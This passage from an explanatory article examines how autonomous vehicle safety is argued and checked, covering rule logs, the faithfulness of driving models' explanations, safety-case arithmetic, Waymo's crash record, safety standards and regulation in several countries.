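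The margin is useful even without a crash, because a fleet operator could search the log for cars that came within a metre of the limit and find a bad parameter before it causes one. The log should also record which checks the car skipped and why. In Tempe, the most informative entry would have been from 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the software had detected an object 49 metres ahead and left it out of the check because it was not in the car's path.

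A log like this can identify a fault that some public filings leave unclear. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to giving too much weight to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If the log shows the construction zone in the scene state, the ranking was wrong. Otherwise, perception failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, is clearer. It describes a car that detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, so the fault was in the response.

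### What it leaves out

When perception misses an object completely, the log has no entry for it. After the Cruise car first stopped, a distance rule would have recorded an unobstructed road and a permitted command. Without the camera recording, an investigator would have found nothing unusual. The log is therefore useful only alongside the raw sensor data, which investigators can use to reconstruct the true state.

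A log that records only present quantities can also miss errors in the information software carries over from one moment to the next. In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. With the articulated bus, it kept an outdated estimate of the hidden front section. Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar event that preceded one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. RSS conditions use only present quantities, so engineers also need to log each object's identity and history to detect such errors.

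The log also doesn't show why a network misread the scene. The NTSB's data show to a tenth of a second when the lidar label changed from "other" to "bicycle", but not what in the laser returns caused the change. The woman's dark coat or the angle of the bicycle might explain it, but a rule log could not show which explanation is right.

Outsiders can use a log only if the company shares it. According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

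### Whether rules explain a crash or move the question

Supporters of explicit rules can point to how outsiders used them in these cases. Uber had a written design for not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, with thresholds and a stated reason. The NTSB could therefore examine that decision and conclude that it had increased the risk, and Uber could remove it. Koopman could compare Cruise's acceleration with the wording of the traffic code. If the same behaviour had come from a network's weights, the NTSB and Koopman could have criticised the result but would have had no specific rule to object to.

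The opposing argument is that rules leave errors in learned perception unexplained. A distance rule would not have braked 2.6 seconds before the Tempe crash because the scene state contained a stationary bicycle beside the car's path, but the rule doesn't explain why the scene state contained that. A readable rule may even make the whole car seem better understood than it is, because engineers can read the rule but not the perception system that failed.

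The objection is correct about Tempe and about the woman under the Cruise car, but moving the question still makes it easier to answer. People can label whether a person was in the road, and engineers can then collect similar scenes, measure how often the network gets them wrong and test a new version on them. There is no such label for why a network decided to continue. At least three of the four cases also involved faults outside perception that explicit rules could expose or correct: the delayed braking in Tempe, the Cruise car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the ranking at the school bus.

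Not knowing why a network misread a scene matters most for repairs, because nobody can tell how many other scenes a repair covers. In June 2026, Waymo updated its software to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them higher and slow the car when it might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and took them off freeways while it worked on a remedy. The new incidents may have had a different cause from the old ones, but the June repair evidently did not cover enough scenes.

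### Explanations from the driving model itself

An end-to-end model can also produce explanations, such as a list of detected objects or a written account of its reasoning, but these may have had little to do with its choice of path. A rule log, by contrast, records the gap that the rule used to calculate the limit, so anyone can change the gap and work out how the limit would change.

The simulator failures described earlier show the problem with object lists. When TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way and planned to drive on, an investigator could have seen from its output that perception had worked, but not why the plan failed to account for the vehicle. PlanT 2.0 is more troubling because its swerves around construction sites looked sensible until researchers removed the cones it had been reacting to.

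The same doubt applies to written reasoning. The consistency reported for Alpamayo-R1 measures only whether the text and the path agree, which they can do even if the text did not influence the path. If PlanT had been able to write, "moving left to avoid the construction site" would have matched its path and misled anyone who relied on it. The cone experiment suggests a better test, in which researchers change one thing at a time, such as removing the pedestrian from the images or altering the sentence about the pedestrian, and check whether the planned path changes as the explanation implies.

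Even a completely faithful explanation could cover only what the rule log records. In the Tempe crash, it might have read "bicycle in the next lane, no need to slow down". That would accurately report the scene state the rules used, but it would not explain why the perception system misread the scene.

Written reasoning has a clear advantage over a guard's log because it can cover decisions that involved no rule. The log covers only the moments when the guard checked something, so it would not explain why a learned planner chose one lane over another, or why Cruise's prediction model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way. A readable intermediate step can be useful when the decision actually depends on it, as with the school bus in Austin. The car stopped, sent a question about whether the bus had active signals, and drove on after a person answered "No". Because the NTSB had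 the question and the answer, it could identify the wrong answer as the step just before the violation without interpreting the network.

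## Combining proofs, tests and road miles in one safety argument

Before a car goes into service, an assessor has to estimate how often the assumptions behind its safety proof will fail. The proof covers the rule, labelled recordings give an error rate for perception, and road miles show how the whole car performs. Engineers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that divides one claim about the car into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

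### A worked example

Suppose the claim concerns how often a car hits the vehicle ahead. Once every 100 hours, the car will hit that vehicle unless the rule layer brakes. A billion hours of driving then contain ten million such situations. The figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Chance of failure in each danger | Crashes per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The following-distance rule is correct | Proof | 0 | 0 |
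| The driver ahead brakes no harder than the rule assumes | Traffic recordings | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| Perception reports the danger, or a separate checker does | Labelled recordings | 1 in 1,000 for perception, then 1 in 100 for the checker | 100 |
| The car brakes as hard as the rule requires | Brake and tyre tests | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| The list leaves nothing out | Expert review, incident reports | Unknown | Unknown |

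The known risks add up to 120 crashes per billion hours, and missed dangers account for 100 of them. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Crashes per billion hours |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Drivers ahead never brake too hard | 110 |
| Perception misses 1 danger in 10,000 | 30 |
| The checker misses 1 in 10 of the dangers that perception missed | 1,020 |

The checker's failure rate is the hardest figure to establish. An assessor has to measure it on dangers that perception missed, because the checker and perception may share blind spots. In this example, perception misses one danger every 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the checker fails on at most 1 in 100 of these dangers, the assessor needs about 300 cases without a checker failure, which would take about 30 million hours of driving to collect. Simulation and recordings of difficult scenes can supply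 cases faster, but the assessor then has to assume that those cases resemble the misses on real roads.

Road miles can test the total crash rate. Over nine million hours, the original figures predict about one crash, while a checker that misses 1 in 10 would lead to about nine. If a fleet has no such crash in that time, that is strong evidence against the 1 in 10 miss rate, but it doesn't confirm the original figures, because the true rate could still be as high as 330 crashes per billion hours.

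### A model built from recorded hazards

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel based their calculation in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022) partly on real traffic. Their model puts a car in one of five states: normal driving, a perceived hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard noticed late, or a false alarm. Every state except normal driving can lead to an accident.

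The hazards came from drone recordings of cars travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on German motorways. A hazard was any moment when two cars could collide within five seconds under set assumptions about braking and acceleration. On average, a new hazard began 18 seconds after the previous one ended, so a car would meet well over a million hazards in 9,100 hours of driving (roughly a million kilometres).

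If the car always handled the hazards it perceived but overlooked 1 in 10,000, it had an almost 2% chance of an accident over those 9,100 hours. Overlooking 5 in 10,000 raised the chance to 8%. In the model, the chance of an accident was far more sensitive to failures of safety monitors, which include rule layers such as RSS. It was over 80% if the response failed for one in a million correctly perceived hazards.

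This differs from the worked example, where perception dominates the risk, because the two make different assumptions about what happens after a miss. The worked example assumes that every danger missed by both perception and the checker ends in a crash. Popov and colleagues assume that only about 1 in 9,000 overlooked hazards leads to a crash, because most of their hazards are everyday situations that resolve themselves. They had no suitable data for this figure. If it were 1 in 100, overlooking 1 hazard in 10,000 would cause as many accidents as a monitor that fails once in a million.

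They also found that how long a hazard stays overlooked has almost no effect. This result follows directly from the model's assumption that each overlooked hazard has a fixed chance of causing an accident, however long the miss lasts. Under the RSS formula, however, a longer miss requires a larger gap.

The model is still useful for deciding which figures to measure carefully. It also shows that the acceptable rate of perception failures can be higher than the acceptable crash rate, because many failures happen when nothing dangerous is nearby.

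### The argument against counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the simpler approach of driving the car and counting deaths takes too many miles. They put the risk of human driving at one death per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, a target inspired by airbags and aviation, so the required distance becomes 30 billion miles. If engineers change one line of the planning software, they have to start again, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

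Even these distances are too short for a firm conclusion. A car exactly as dangerous as the assumed human driver would have a 37% chance of completing 30 million miles without a death. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as that driver takes about 90 million miles without a death, and showing the thousandfold improvement takes about 90 billion.

The assumed human rate is also too high for the United States. NHTSA counted about 42,500 road deaths in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.4 per million hours at 30 miles per hour. A car would have to drive about 225 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as this average.

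Miles also differ in value, since a company can collect them on empty roads. Simulated miles are cheaper, and Waymo reviews tens of billions of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator may correctly predict accidents for one driving policy but not for the next. For example, it may not model how human drivers react when a new policy occasionally does something strange that confuses them.

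### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The crash counts below follow from its published rates and percentages.

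| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The injury figure assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, comes closer to a demanding comparison. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

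Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a study of 56.7 million miles. That study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has also checked the record independently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported between 2021 and 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The judgement is subjective and the mileage came from Waymo, but the researchers did not have to estimate how many crashes people fail to report.

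Results varied by city. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the variation.

Most serious Waymo crashes seem to have started with someone else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. In one rear-end crash, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. If it didn't, the false detection was a safety-critical ghost. Popov and colleagues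 model false alarms as almost harmless, so crashes like this are worth counting separately.

### What the record supports on deaths

Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Reports describe at least two deaths during the period its record covers. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, another car then hit the motorcycle, and the motorcyclist died. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes a former Waymo adviser who said Waymo was "apparently not at fault".

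A third death came after the period ended. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

The next table shows the highest death rates consistent with 271.3 million miles of driving, at 95% confidence, and compares them with the human average and several targets. It assumes an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

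| | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's upper limit, counting no deaths | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Waymo's upper limit, counting two deaths | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| US average, 2022 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Human rate assumed in the RSS paper | 3.3 | 10 |
| RSS target | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Even with both deaths counted, Waymo's death rate is lower than the human rate that the RSS paper assumed. It is lower than the actual US average only if neither death counts. Leaving them out makes the comparison unfair, because the human average includes deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless, though it would be reasonable for judging whether Waymo's software causes deaths. However, the human average divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so a death in a two-car crash counts once, whereas Waymo's record would count that death if either car were a Waymo. A fairer human rate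 would count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash and would be higher.

Waymo averaged about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, driving the 90 billion miles required for the thousandfold target would take about 440 years.

The argument about restarting after every change holds for deaths but is too strict for injuries. If Waymo released new software once a month, a month without a death would show only that the new version's death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, 13 times the national average. But over the same distance human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo about 11, so a month would be enough to notice if most of that advantage had disappeared. A month would not be enough to detect a rare new fault. The August 2025 update that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses caused no injuries, so it would not have shown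 up in these figures.

### What the standards ask of learned perception

Road miles alone cannot establish that a new version is safe, so the main standards also call for a safety argument from developers. None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a perception network.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a pedestrian the system fails to detect. Developers have to identify the weaknesses of each function and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun in front of a camera. They test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria they choose and justify themselves.

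UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it. The case must address a list of topics, including sensor limits, training data and objects the network may not recognise. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the case's assumptions still hold once the car is in service. In the worked example, one indicator would be how often the checker finds an obstacle that perception missed.

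ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is the most specific about machine learning. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the whole car, specify what the data sets must contain, and check that the data meet that specification. They must then argue that the trained network satisfies its requirements, and monitor it after release. A perception contract could serve as one of these requirements, with the measured conformance as evidence.

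### What the law requires

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets an explicit distance rule, such as a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. It also requires the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, which would require manufacturers to provide a safety case and have a safety management system.

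EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires an approval authority to assess the manufacturer's safety argument, audit its safety management and test the vehicle. Its indicative criterion is one death per 10 million hours, which is a hundred times less strict than the RSS target. Waymo's record could not demonstrate even this rate, because doing so would take about 900 million miles without a death.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's comparison with all drivers does not directly measure safety against that standard. The government planned to have the full approval system in place in the second half of 2027.

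In the United States, companies do not need federal approval before using their driving software, but they must report crashes to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues explain that NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that the federal system for monitoring these cars needs improvement, and that without mileage nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate. States can add their own rules, and California requires permits for testing and commercial service.

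In November 2023, four Chinese ministries began a national pilot programme that requires manufacturers to pass tests and a safety assessment before their cars can use automated driving on approved roads. The first two approvals, in December 2025, were for cars whose drivers must be ready to take over. The robotaxi service Apollo Go reported more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but Understanding AI notes that the government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

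### Whether road statistics are enough

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by arguing that regulators should judge these cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", Smart Cities Dive reports. He warned against overreacting to a viral video or an isolated incident.

There is a strong technical case for this view. A crash rate reflects every failure of perception, every mistake in the rules and every danger that the safety case left out. It also includes the effects of two channels failing together, so nobody has to estimate how often that happens. The worked example and Popov and colleagues' model both depend on assumed figures, while Waymo's injury figures count actual crashes. Waiting for a better argument can also do harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that introducing cars only slightly safer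 than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

The opposing view is that a good road record applies only to the software, roads and conditions that produced it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped and because catastrophic crashes are rare. The record also does not show how much Waymo's validation layer contributed, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether that layer would be safe with a different perception system. Waymo uses its safety case, not these statistics, to decide before release whether new software is safe enough. It treats the road record as a check on that process.

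Supporters of statistical evidence can reply that the record now covers five urban areas and many software versions, so it is some evidence of how reliably Waymo develops software, as well as of how any one version performs. That inference is fair for another software update in the same cities but much weaker for a new type of road.

Freeway driving has already tested this kind of safety argument. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt near the construction site and there was no collision. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From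 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state.

Adkins's warning about isolated incidents does not fit this case well, because the incursions continued after Waymo's June repair. Waiting for the crash rate would also have meant waiting for workers or passengers to get hurt. If a safety case assumes that the car will recognise and avoid closed lanes, each incursion counts as a failure of that assumption, whether or not anyone was in the way.
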